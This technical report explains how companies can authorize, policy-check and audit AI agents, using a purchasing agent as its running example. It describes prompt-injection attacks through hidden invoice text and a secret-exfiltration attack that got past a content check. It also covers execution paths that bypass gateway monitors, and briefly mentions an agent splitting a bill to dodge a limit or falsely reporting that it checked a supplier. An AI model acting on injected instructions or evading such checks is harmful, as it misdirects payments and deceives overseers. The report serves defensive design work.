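Tallam gives the example of a bank's agent that works for a customer-service representative, who acts for a customer. The representative may be able to open thousands of accounts, but while the agent is working for one customer, it can reach only that customer's account. This is because the chain of authority includes the customer, whose authority covers only that account.

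Tallam describes a permission as a combination of a resource, an operation, constraints and an expiry time. If the parent's permission is "approve up to $10,000", then "approve up to $5,000" is a different combination, so under a literal reading of the definition it would not be in the parent's set, even though it is narrower. Software therefore has to compare the actions each permission allows. This is easy for amounts but harder when one permission depends on the supplier and the other on the department or the date.

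Tallam built the core of the system and generated 5,000 random delegation chains up to six deep. The software computed the correct permissions for all of them and rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a permission that the parent lacked. In a separate test with chains of one to sixteen links and a policy of 32 clauses, decisions took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99% took less than 20. Tallam estimates that an agent can tolerate a delay of at least 100 milliseconds per action, which is thousands of times longer than these decisions took.

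These results show that the code follows its own definition, but they provide little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker. Tallam simulated the agent and the systems that enforce decisions. The timings are best read as a rough order of magnitude, since chains of one link took longer on average (11.0 microseconds) than chains of four (4.9). The published procedure also doesn't check the signatures, so a real system would probably be slower. Even so, speed looks unlikely to be the obstacle. Getting existing payment systems and databases to accept chains at all would be harder.

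### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. Agents easily become confused deputies because they take requests in ordinary language.

Suppose a purchasing agent is authorized to approve invoices, and an intern who lacks that authority asks it to approve a friend's invoice for $8,400. If the payment system checks only the agent's authority, the payment goes through. If the system checks the whole delegation chain, it allows only actions that both the intern and the agent are permitted to take, so it blocks the payment.

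Tallam argues that attenuation rules out the confused deputy by construction, but this is true only of people in the chain, such as the intern. A supplier outside the chain might hide text in an invoice telling the agent to pay $8,400 into a new bank account. The chain would still run from the head of purchasing to the agent, and both are allowed to approve that amount. Tallam's architecture blocks an injected instruction at this stage only if the instruction requires authority that the chain lacks, so it would stop a $50,000 payment but allow the $8,400 one.

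The OpenID Foundation describes another version among groups of agents. When one agent calls a second, which calls a third, each connection may be secure even though the messages don't show who made the original request. An attacker who controls one agent can then pose as the others. If one agent can read email and another can move money, the attacker gains both abilities. The audience field gives some protection, because the payment system should reject a token addressed to the supplier database.

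### Tying a token to its holder and to one payment

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. One protection is proof of possession, which ties a token to its holder's private key.

Kasselman and colleagues describe methods that sign each request. Signing is useful when traffic passes through a proxy that ends one encrypted connection and opens another, because the payment system would otherwise authenticate the proxy instead of the agent. Developers have to choose carefully which parts of a request to sign. In one method, the standard field for a request's target covers the path but not the server's address or the type of request, so the signature must include those separately.

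Proof of possession does not limit what the rightful holder does with a token. An access token for approving invoices works for any invoice until it expires. The payment system may also pass the token among several internal services. An attacker who stole a usable token from one of them might start a new payment or raise the amount.

In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose that the first service to receive a request should exchange the access token for one tied to a single transaction. Their example is a token for buying 100 Microsoft shares that expires after six minutes. Each internal service can read the action, the stock and the quantity, and detect any change to them. For the purchasing agent, the token could contain the invoice number, the $8,400 amount and the supplier's bank account.

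This protects the details once they are inside the payment system. If the agent has already entered the wrong bank account, the token will preserve that error.

Transaction Tokens also depart from strict attenuation. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a token to outlast the one it came from and let the issuing service choose a different scope. Tallam's rule forbids extending a token's lifetime at all. The exception seems tolerable for a token that can complete only one payment, but a company that relies on the subset rule should know about this exception.

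### Drafts for agents at the IETF

Token exchange is an approved standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but most agent-specific work is still in draft. Transaction Tokens, which also serve ordinary software, are close to approval. The working group has agreed on the draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues and set a target of December 2026 for sending it to the IETF's steering group. A related IETF draft would add one field for the agent performing the action and another for the person or system that initiated it.

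In September, a different working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The July version aimed to show how existing standards fit together for agents and where they fall short. It proposed no new protocol.

One of its more useful rules is that the authorization server, rather than the agent, should obtain a person's approval. The purchasing agent must refer a $24,000 invoice to the head of purchasing. If the head of purchasing approves it in the agent's own window, the payment system has no evidence of the approval except the agent's report. Kasselman and colleagues would have the server ask the head of purchasing directly, for example through a phone notification, and then issue a new grant. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications does not suit approvals that become necessary halfway through a task.

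*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for recording which agents acted in a longer delegation chain. Token exchange lets a token list earlier actors, but it has no common rules for building, preserving or checking that list, so developers invent their own. Under the proposal, each chain keeps one identifier from start to finish, and an agent joins the list only when it acts towards another service. In the simpler versions, everyone relies on the authorization server's account of the chain. In the stronger versions, each agent also signs its own step, which gives an auditor separate evidence that the agent took part.

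### A valid grant for the wrong payment

An agent can make a mistaken payment even when every token in the delegation chain is genuine. Several readers who commented on NIST's *Back to the Future* raised this objection. One pointed out that after an agent receives authority, it may switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to its goal. The company could then lose track of whether the agent was doing what anyone had intended, even if each authorization was valid. Another argued that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

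The drafts largely leave this problem to others. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission", which people usually express in ordinary language, but they exclude from their draft how to translate a mission into permissions. Prasad and colleagues exclude business authorization. Tulshibagwale and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem, because they say the scope of a Transaction Token should capture the transaction's purpose as narrowly as possible. But the scope in their example, "trade.stocks", names a type of action, not its purpose.

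The objection is correct, but a company can turn part of a purpose into facts that software can check. For example, the head of purchasing wants to pay real suppliers for goods the company ordered. The authorization server could refuse to issue a token for a payment unless the invoice matched an open purchase order and the bank account matched the supplier's file. Hidden text in an invoice then could not redirect the money unless the attacker had also altered the file. Software would still struggle to judge whether the price was sensible or the goods were useful. The company would also have to think of the conditions in advance, and it would miss some.

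A head of purchasing who has to confirm every payment may stop checking them carefully. NIST warns that people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, which attackers already exploit by flooding their targets with login prompts. It mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to reduce the number of requests. The purchasing agent could ask for confirmation only for new suppliers and changed bank details, where a mistake would be costly and the head of purchasing may have information that the software lacks.

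### Chains that cross between organisations

Inside the manufacturer, one authorization server can keep a record of every agent and permission. A supplier's ordering system uses a different server, which does not accept the manufacturer's tokens by default. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent first exchange its token for a signed grant addressed to the supplier's server, then present the grant there to receive a token for the ordering system. This works only if the supplier's server already trusts the manufacturer's.

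The OpenID Foundation reports that companies usually establish this trust by hand, keeping lists of approved partners and registering keys one at a time. It recommends having shared authorities vouch for each organisation's keys and signed details, and cites its own standard, OpenID Federation, as an example. The foundation has an interest in promoting its standard, but managing trust by hand is difficult for a manufacturer with several hundred suppliers.

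Even two companies that trust each other may be unable to enforce the subset rule, because each service defines its own scopes. If the manufacturer grants "place-orders" and the supplier's server issues "standard-buyer", no program can tell whether the second is contained in the first until the companies agree on what both labels allow. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related gap in existing standards, which have no uniform way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token.

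Companies may also want to hide parts of a chain that could reveal how they organise their work. Prasad and colleagues let a company disclose the whole chain, selected parts or only the current actor. But a supplier who sees only the current actor cannot refuse requests that came through an agent it distrusts. In *Txn-Token Chaining Profile*, Fletcher (2026) looks for a way to carry the authority behind a transaction to a partner without exposing internal credentials. Ordinary Transaction Tokens cannot do this, because services outside the trust domain that issued them must reject them. For now, a supplier's simplest protection is a contract that makes the manufacturer responsible for any order its agents place.

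## Checking each action against a policy

A contract determines who pays for a bad order after an agent has placed it. To prevent bad orders and payments, the manufacturer has to check each action against its rules before the action takes effect.

When the model requests the approval tool for the $8,400 invoice, an enforcement point intercepts the request before anything is approved. The enforcement point could be a proxy between the harness and its tools or part of the payment system. It sends the policy engine the agent's identity, the requested action, the invoice involved, and any other facts the rules need. The policy engine evaluates the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until the head of purchasing decides. After a block, the harness usually passes an error message to the model, which can try something else.

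A policy check can reach the wrong decision if its inputs are inaccurate. The enforcement point should therefore take the agent's identity from its credential and the supplier's bank account from the company's own file, because the model could be wrong about either. It can take the amount from the tool call, provided the payment system pays exactly that amount.

### The $10,000 rule in code

In plain pseudocode, the purchasing agent's rule might look like this:

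```
when the purchasing agent asks to approve an invoice:
    if the currency is not US dollars, block
    if the amount is $10,000 or less, allow
    if the head of purchasing has approved this invoice, allow
    otherwise, ask the head of purchasing
when no rule covers a request, block
```

A policy engine needs the rule in a language it can evaluate. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list Cedar, Rego and CEL among the languages that products for controlling agents use. In Cedar, which Amazon developed, the rule could be:

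```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"approveInvoice",
  resource is Invoice
)
when {
  resource.currency == "USD" &&
  (resource.amountInCents <= 1000000 ||
   (context has approvedBy &&
    context.approvedBy == Employee::"head-of-purchasing"))
};
```

The first block identifies the agent, the action and the type of thing the action affects, and the "when" block adds conditions. Cedar denies any request that no "permit" rule matches, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". So the company could forbid payments to any account other than the one in the supplier's file by adding a second rule, without changing this rule.

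Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the enforcement point has to handle human approval. When Cedar denies a $24,000 invoice, the enforcement point can send the invoice to the head of purchasing for approval and, if it is approved, resubmit the request with the "approvedBy" field filled in. The agent must not be able to fill in that field, or it could approve its own invoices. The currency condition is easy to forget, but without it the agent could approve an invoice for 10,000 pounds, which is worth more than $10,000.

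### What makes a check dependable

Since the 1970s, security engineers have used the term "reference monitor" for a mechanism that checks every access against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies the three classic requirements for a reference monitor to agents. The monitor must check every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify.

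Checking every action is hard because an agent can act in many ways. Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect. A gateway between the harness and its tools checks only the tool calls that pass through it, so it misses a file that a tool inside the harness writes directly, a background process that keeps running after its tool call has ended, and a job that the agent adds to the computer's scheduler. Five of the 15 paths bypass every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A control in the kernel can observe most paths, but it has little information about what the actions mean. For example, it can detect that a process opened a network connection, but not which invoice the connection was for.

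Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions, seven of which were tool calls. A gateway combined with the harness's own permission checks checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and missed every tool call. Together, the two arrangements checked 14 of the 15 actions, which is a good reason to use both. However, the replayed actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the findings about the other paths come from analysis.

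The purchasing agent is easier to check than most agents because it has no command line. The company can also put the check in the payment system, which every payment must go through. A coding agent's work may touch any file on the machine, so there is no single place to put the check.

A check in the payment system is also harder to tamper with than one in the harness. The policy needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit it is effectively unrestricted.

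Because people must be able to verify the monitor, a simple policy engine suits the role better than a language model that judges each action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested such a judge on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data the agent reads. The judge, a small model, scored each tool call the agent proposed. It reduced successful attacks, but only by stopping 78% of all proposed calls, and 91% in the banking tasks. A larger model would probably judge better, but nobody could verify how it would respond to every input.

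### When harmless steps add up to a breach

The Cedar rule above checks one invoice at a time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many of the breaches companies care about come from a sequence of actions, which they call a path. In one example, an agent preparing a report is allowed to read customer and financial records and to email the report to someone outside the company, but doing one after the other could leak confidential data.

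Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details, such as its purpose and owner. P is the path so far, and s is the action the agent proposes to take next. Σ is information about the whole organisation, such as which other agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce a decision.

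Under the rule against data leaks, an action's score depends on what the agent has already read. Each data source has a sensitivity label, and the system stores the highest label the agent has read. Suppose the financial records are labeled 8 out of 10. Reading them scores 0 because nothing leaves the company, but the email then scores 0.8 (8/10). If the agent had read only published prices, labeled 0, the same email would have scored 0.

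When several policies apply, the system combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The organisation sets thresholds that determine whether the system allows the action, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent, for example by giving it a hint or asking a person to approve the action. An approval becomes a step in the path, so a policy that requires one will then return a lower score.

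Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An instruction in the prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it cannot block an action.

A rule about paths could catch the $24,000 bill split into three invoices by adding up what the agent has approved for each supplier. If two copies of the agent each approve some of the invoices, neither copy's path contains the full total, so the rule also needs the shared information in Σ. Kaptein and colleagues describe a working engine in which this information can lag slightly behind events, so two approvals made at the same moment might both pass. For payments, keeping the running total in the payment system and updating it before each payment goes out would be safer.

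The leak rule would work badly for the supplier checker, whose job is to read a supplier's file and then search public registers. If the file has a high label, every later search would look like a leak. The company could have the checker search the registers before opening the file. It could also use a more precise rule that depends on where the data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor outside the agent that supports such rules by tracking which messages and tool results influenced each proposed action.

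The probabilities are the weakest part of the proposal. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to calibrate the scores. The engine they describe, from Kaptein's company Kyvvu, treats scores as measures of severity, not probabilities. The formula for combining scores also assumes that policies are independent, so ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, even if all ten depend on the same fact. But the main idea doesn't depend on probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be yes-or-no rules about a few stored facts, such as whether a person has approved the action, and such rules would be enough for the purchasing agent.

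### Hostile instructions in an invoice

Hiding instructions for an agent in an invoice is a form of prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues treat it as an authorisation problem because the harm comes from the agent's action. They compare it to SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into ordinary web forms. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, so that the text could not become a command, rather than by getting better at detecting malicious input. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so developers cannot use the same solution inside a model.

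Filters and special training make injection less likely to succeed, but they don't guarantee that it will fail. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, most of which failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them. They also cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. Many newer defences therefore assume that the model may follow a hostile instruction, and limit what it can do if that happens.

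*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments. It applies the tool's "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules, and blocks the call if no rule matches. After blocking a call, it can end the task, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can continue with its real task.

A language model drafts Progent's rules for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow only calls that the old rules also allowed, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. This is similar to attenuation, except that the permissions shrink over time instead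 of along a chain of agents.

AgentSpec, another rule language for agents, gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user or substitute a different action.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, changes the design of the agent itself. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. One turns the user's request into a short program and never reads untrusted data. The other reads documents and extracts values from them, but has no tools. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a rule at every tool call. If an invoice contained a false bank account number, CaMeL would record that the number came from the invoice, and a rule could block the payment.

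CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. In their example, a security agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would catch a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT catches it beforehand and sends the plan back for repair. It can also require that an action eventually happens, such as closing an open incident ticket.

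One of CaMeLoT's sample rules forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. That rule would stop the purchasing agent from paying anyone, because every amount comes from a supplier's invoice. The company would have to take the amount from its own purchase order and use the invoice only for comparison.

Hostile text can also pass from one agent to another. Hostile text on a page in a public register might affect the supplier checker's two-line report, which the purchasing agent then reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents to deal with this kind of attack.

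### How the defences perform in tests

These defences look very good on AgentDojo. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports from Progent's revised evaluation that, when nobody was attacking, the agent completed 76.3% of its tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it. Under attack, it completed 61.3% with Progent and 54.0% without it. On a separate benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without a defence, and that none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL almost tripled the amount of text going into and out of the model.

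Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo is too predictable, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They built 60 harder tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life, averaging about seven steps each. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way, such as a request to log in before paying. They combined these tasks with hostile instructions to make 560 attack cases. The table gives results for agents using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It includes DRIFT, a defence that starts from a plan but can revise it.

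| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | None | 79.4% | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 76.3% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| AgentDyn | DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it fixes its program at the start, and these tasks cannot be planned in advance. Progent had difficulty assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. The low attack rates in the last three rows partly reflect these failures, since an agent that can barely complete its own tasks will also rarely carry out an attacker's.

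These results may understate what the defences can do in practice. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so they could not refer a doubtful action to a person. Progent also did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 25% of tasks with it and 52% without a defence. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 55% of tasks, but 9% of attacks succeeded. That rate may be acceptable for a shopping assistant whose owner confirms each purchase, but not for an agent that makes payments on its own.

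The purchasing agent's work is more like AgentDojo's tasks than AgentDyn's. The agent follows nearly the same steps for every invoice and has only five tools, so strict rules should interfere little with its work. They would interfere much more with an assistant that handles whatever its owner asks for.

Most of these tests used attacks that had not been adapted to the defence. In a small test on a weak open model, Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one handwritten attack template, and a determined attacker would try many.

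A check made before an action can also go out of date while the action is under way. In 1,000 simulated trials by Qin, Luan and colleagues (*Harnessing Embodied Agents*, 2026), a control system for robots intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started. When conditions changed during an action, the robot carried on unsafely in 100% of cases without continuous monitoring and in 22.2% with it. Similarly, if the payment system schedules one of the purchasing agent's payments for next month, it should repeat the check on the day the money leaves, because the supplier's file may have changed by then.

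### Who writes the rules

The head of purchasing knows the limit and its exceptions but probably can't write Cedar, while the developers who can may not know, for example, that some suppliers legitimately use a separate account for deposits. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates, so that a manager only has to fill in values such as the amount and the approver. They also recommend running a new rule without enforcing it at first, to see what it would have blocked.

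Progent's results suggest that a model can draft useful rules. Fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded with any of the several drafting models tested. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every later expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes to the rules were expansions, so this review need not take much time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that letting a model update them creates a new weakness, because only the prompt protects the model from manipulation. It recommends having a separate model evaluate each update.

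This criticism is strongest when a company approves expansions automatically, as Progent did in its main tests. If expansions need a person's approval, an attacker gains little by manipulating the model, because the solver will still detect any attempted expansion. The solver cannot detect whether the initial rules were too permissive, so a person should review them.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does more of the policy work before the agent starts. A model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of harmless tasks and records of past attacks. A solver then searches for any situation in which the rules would allow something a stated safety property forbids. Each one it finds leads to another revision, and administrators confirm the final rules. Zhang and colleagues report that this substantially reduced successful attacks in both AgentDojo and AgentDyn while preserving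 the agent's usefulness.

The proof in ActGov covers only the safety properties that somebody thought to state. A model also has to supply some facts while the agent is working, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source. If the model gets one wrong, the engine will apply a correct rule to a false description.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this type of error. To let ordinary users write rules such as "never delete anything", Yan had a model sort tools by their consequences. In simulations, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools they should have left alone. When Yan ran the model repeatedly on ten difficult tools, its labels for what the tools do changed between runs for five of them. A company with five tools is better off labelling them by hand.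 For larger organisations, which may already have hundreds of pages of policy, *NOMOS* (2026) proposes compiling written policies into checks on tool calls.

### What rules miss

A policy can approve an upload's destination without checking its contents. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. The attack was a hostile instruction to add the contents of a secret file to the report. With network access cut off, no attack caused harm, but the agent completed only 18 of 32 harmless runs. When a separate program forwarded requests to approved destinations, the harmless uploads worked again, but attacks also succeeded in stealing secrets.

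Singh and Srinivasa then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. Two attacks got past this check by sending the secret value without its label. In a small follow-up test, a rule that accepted only an exact report stopped both attacks they tried, but it also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. Ignoring formatting differences fixed these false rejections. All of these tests used one small model, so the counts matter less than the general problem that tighter rules about content need a precise description of legitimate content. A payment can be described briefly and precisely, but an email or a report usually cannot.

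Some attacks require no forbidden action. *Progent* gives the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product over other valid choices. A supplier could do the same to an agent that selects parts, and every resulting order would be within the agent's limit. Rules on tool calls also do not cover what the agent tells people, so they would not stop the purchasing agent from telling the head of purchasing that it has checked a supplier when it hasn't.

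Permissions and prohibitions also leave out obligations. A company may want the agent to notify the finance department within a day of any urgent payment, but Cedar can only decide whether to allow the payment. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that records such an obligation when it allows an action, but enforcing the obligation afterwards is still partly future work.

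### Asking a person

Sending doubtful actions to a person can help fill these gaps, since a person can notice that a price is absurd or a supplier is unfamiliar. However, people often approve actions they should have questioned.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

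People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, and those with the model's help blocked 54%. People who wrote their own rules blocked 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for the group that reviewed everything. The reason isn't clear, but the rule writers may have been more lenient because they felt their rules already protected them.

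People might reasonably want some of the unrequested actions. In the group that reviewed everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, so blocking fewer actions was not always a failure. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The study still gives reason to avoid rules that mostly require the assistant to ask. The $10,000 limit is a better rule because it settles the smaller invoices and leaves only the larger ones for a person to decide.

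Professionals have similar trouble. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue, so a company shouldn't treat it as evidence that people trust the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

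The most obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic found that letting its coding agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, cut the number of prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This works only if the company sets up the sandbox correctly, and it doesn't help with payments, which have to take effect outside the sandbox. Approving a whole plan in advance, like the "flight plans" that NIST mentions, suits predictable work, but the person may approve the plan before the agent reads the invoice that contains the problem.

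*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking clearly dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones, and asking a person only about the rest. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The purchasing agent could easily use this approach by having the policy engine block payments in other currencies, allow small payments to known accounts, and refer large invoices and changed bank details to the head of purchasing.

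*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. The company can also make more actions recoverable. If the payment system held each payment to a new account for a day, the head of purchasing could cancel a mistaken one during that time, so a hasty approval would be less dangerous.

Even an attentive reviewer needs the right information, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. If a rule about totals sends the third $8,000 invoice to the head of purchasing, the request should also show the two earlier invoices and the $24,000 total, because the third invoice looks ordinary by itself.

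## Recording what an agent does

The request about the third invoice can show the $24,000 total only if the company recorded the first two. The same record will help an auditor who asks about a payment years later, or an investigator tracing how money reached the wrong account.

### What an entry should contain

An entry should state who acted and for whom, which model and policy version were in use, what the agent asked to do, what the policy engine decided, what happened and when. It should also point to the task that the action belonged to. For the $8,400 invoice, a complete entry might look like this, with the hashes and signature shortened:

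```
{
  "entry": 48213,
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:14:07Z",
  "task": "process invoice INV-2291",
  "trace": "7c1e90ab",
  "step": "a4",
  "parent_step": "a1",
  "agent": "manufacturer.example/purchasing/invoice-agent/copy-2",
  "principal": "head-of-purchasing",
  "grant": "g-7740",
  "model": "example-model-2026-09",
  "instructions_version": 14,
  "policy_version": 7,
  "context_hash": "52f0...c8",
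  "action": "approveInvoice",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "S-118",
    "amount": "8400.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "account": "0417-5526"
  },
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason": "amount is $10,000 or less",
  "result": "payment P-5581 scheduled",
  "previous_hash": "e41b...07",
  "signature": "90da...3f"
}
```

A log can easily omit an action's arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the IETF working group's September draft on agent authentication lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action but not details such as its recipient. A log that met only this minimum could record that the agent approved an invoice but not the amount, so nobody could check the $10,000 limit. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, the log cannot show whether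 the agent obeyed the rule, however many events it holds.

The record needs separate fields for the decision and the result because the policy engine may allow a payment that then fails. In Tallam's architecture, the policy engine opens the record when it decides, and each system that carries out the decision adds a signed note of the outcome. An auditor can later run the recorded request through the same policy version and check that the answer is still "allow". But Tallam's record has no field for the session's history, so if a rule depends on a running total, the company should also record the total the engine used.

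Blocked attempts belong in the log too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log recorded only the final email, this would look like routine work. Likewise, three approvals of $8,000 each look much worse if the log shows that the policy engine had just refused a request for $24,000.

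An investigator needs more than these short entries to find out why an agent acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping all of each component's inputs and outputs, including the prompts, the web pages the model read and the reasoning it wrote. Without the text of the invoice, nobody could discover that it contained a hostile instruction. The company can store this bulky material separately and record only its hash in the entry's "context_hash" field. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change.

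### Linking the entries of one task

The supplier checker writes its own entries, possibly on another machine. To connect them with the purchasing agent's, both agents use one trace identifier for the whole task. Each step also has its own identifier and names the step that started it:

| Step | Parent | Agent | Operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | None | Purchasing agent | Process the invoice |
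| a2 | a1 | Purchasing agent | Search purchase orders |
| a3 | a1 | Purchasing agent | Start the supplier checker |
| b1 | a3 | Supplier checker | Read the supplier's file |
| b2 | a3 | Supplier checker | Search company registers |
| a4 | a1 | Purchasing agent | Approve the invoice |

When the purchasing agent starts the supplier checker, it passes on the trace identifier and "a3". An investigator who begins with the payment can then find every step that led to it. If the entry for a3 is missing, the investigator can tell because b1 and b2 still refer to it. However, a faulty or malicious program can write the wrong identifiers.

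OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software. It calls each step a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardises names for operations such as creating an agent, invoking one and running a tool. It also standardises fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens used and any error. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises having the calling agent record the handoff and the sub-agent record its own work under its own name.

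These conventions help different monitoring products read the same data, but developers can't yet treat them as fixed. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The agent conventions published before the move have no fields for the principal, the policy version or the policy decision, so the manufacturer would have to add its own. It would also have to turn off sampling, which monitoring systems often use to save money by keeping only some traces. Sampling is fine for measuring speed, but an auditor asking about one particular payment may need a trace that was discarded.

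### Hash chains

An employee who can edit the log could change $84,000 to $8,400 after the fact. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be the entries, and let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any data into 32 bytes. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the logging software computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore covers its own entry and, through the previous hash, every entry before it. If somebody edits e₃, then h₃ comes out differently, and so do h₄ and all later hashes. If somebody deletes e₃, the next entry still contains h₃ as its previous hash, but the entry now in front of it produces h₂. Swapping two entries breaks the links in the same way.

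The newest entry in a hash chain is unprotected because no later entry refers to it. Tallam deleted one record at a random position from a log in each of 2,000 trials, and a bare chain detected 88.2% of the deletions. It missed only deletions of the last entry, so the 88.2% mainly reflects the length of the test logs, which must have had only about eight entries each. An attacker hiding the latest payment would delete the last entry, and a bare chain would never detect it. When Tallam added a periodic signed statement of the latest hash, the system detected all 2,000 deletions.

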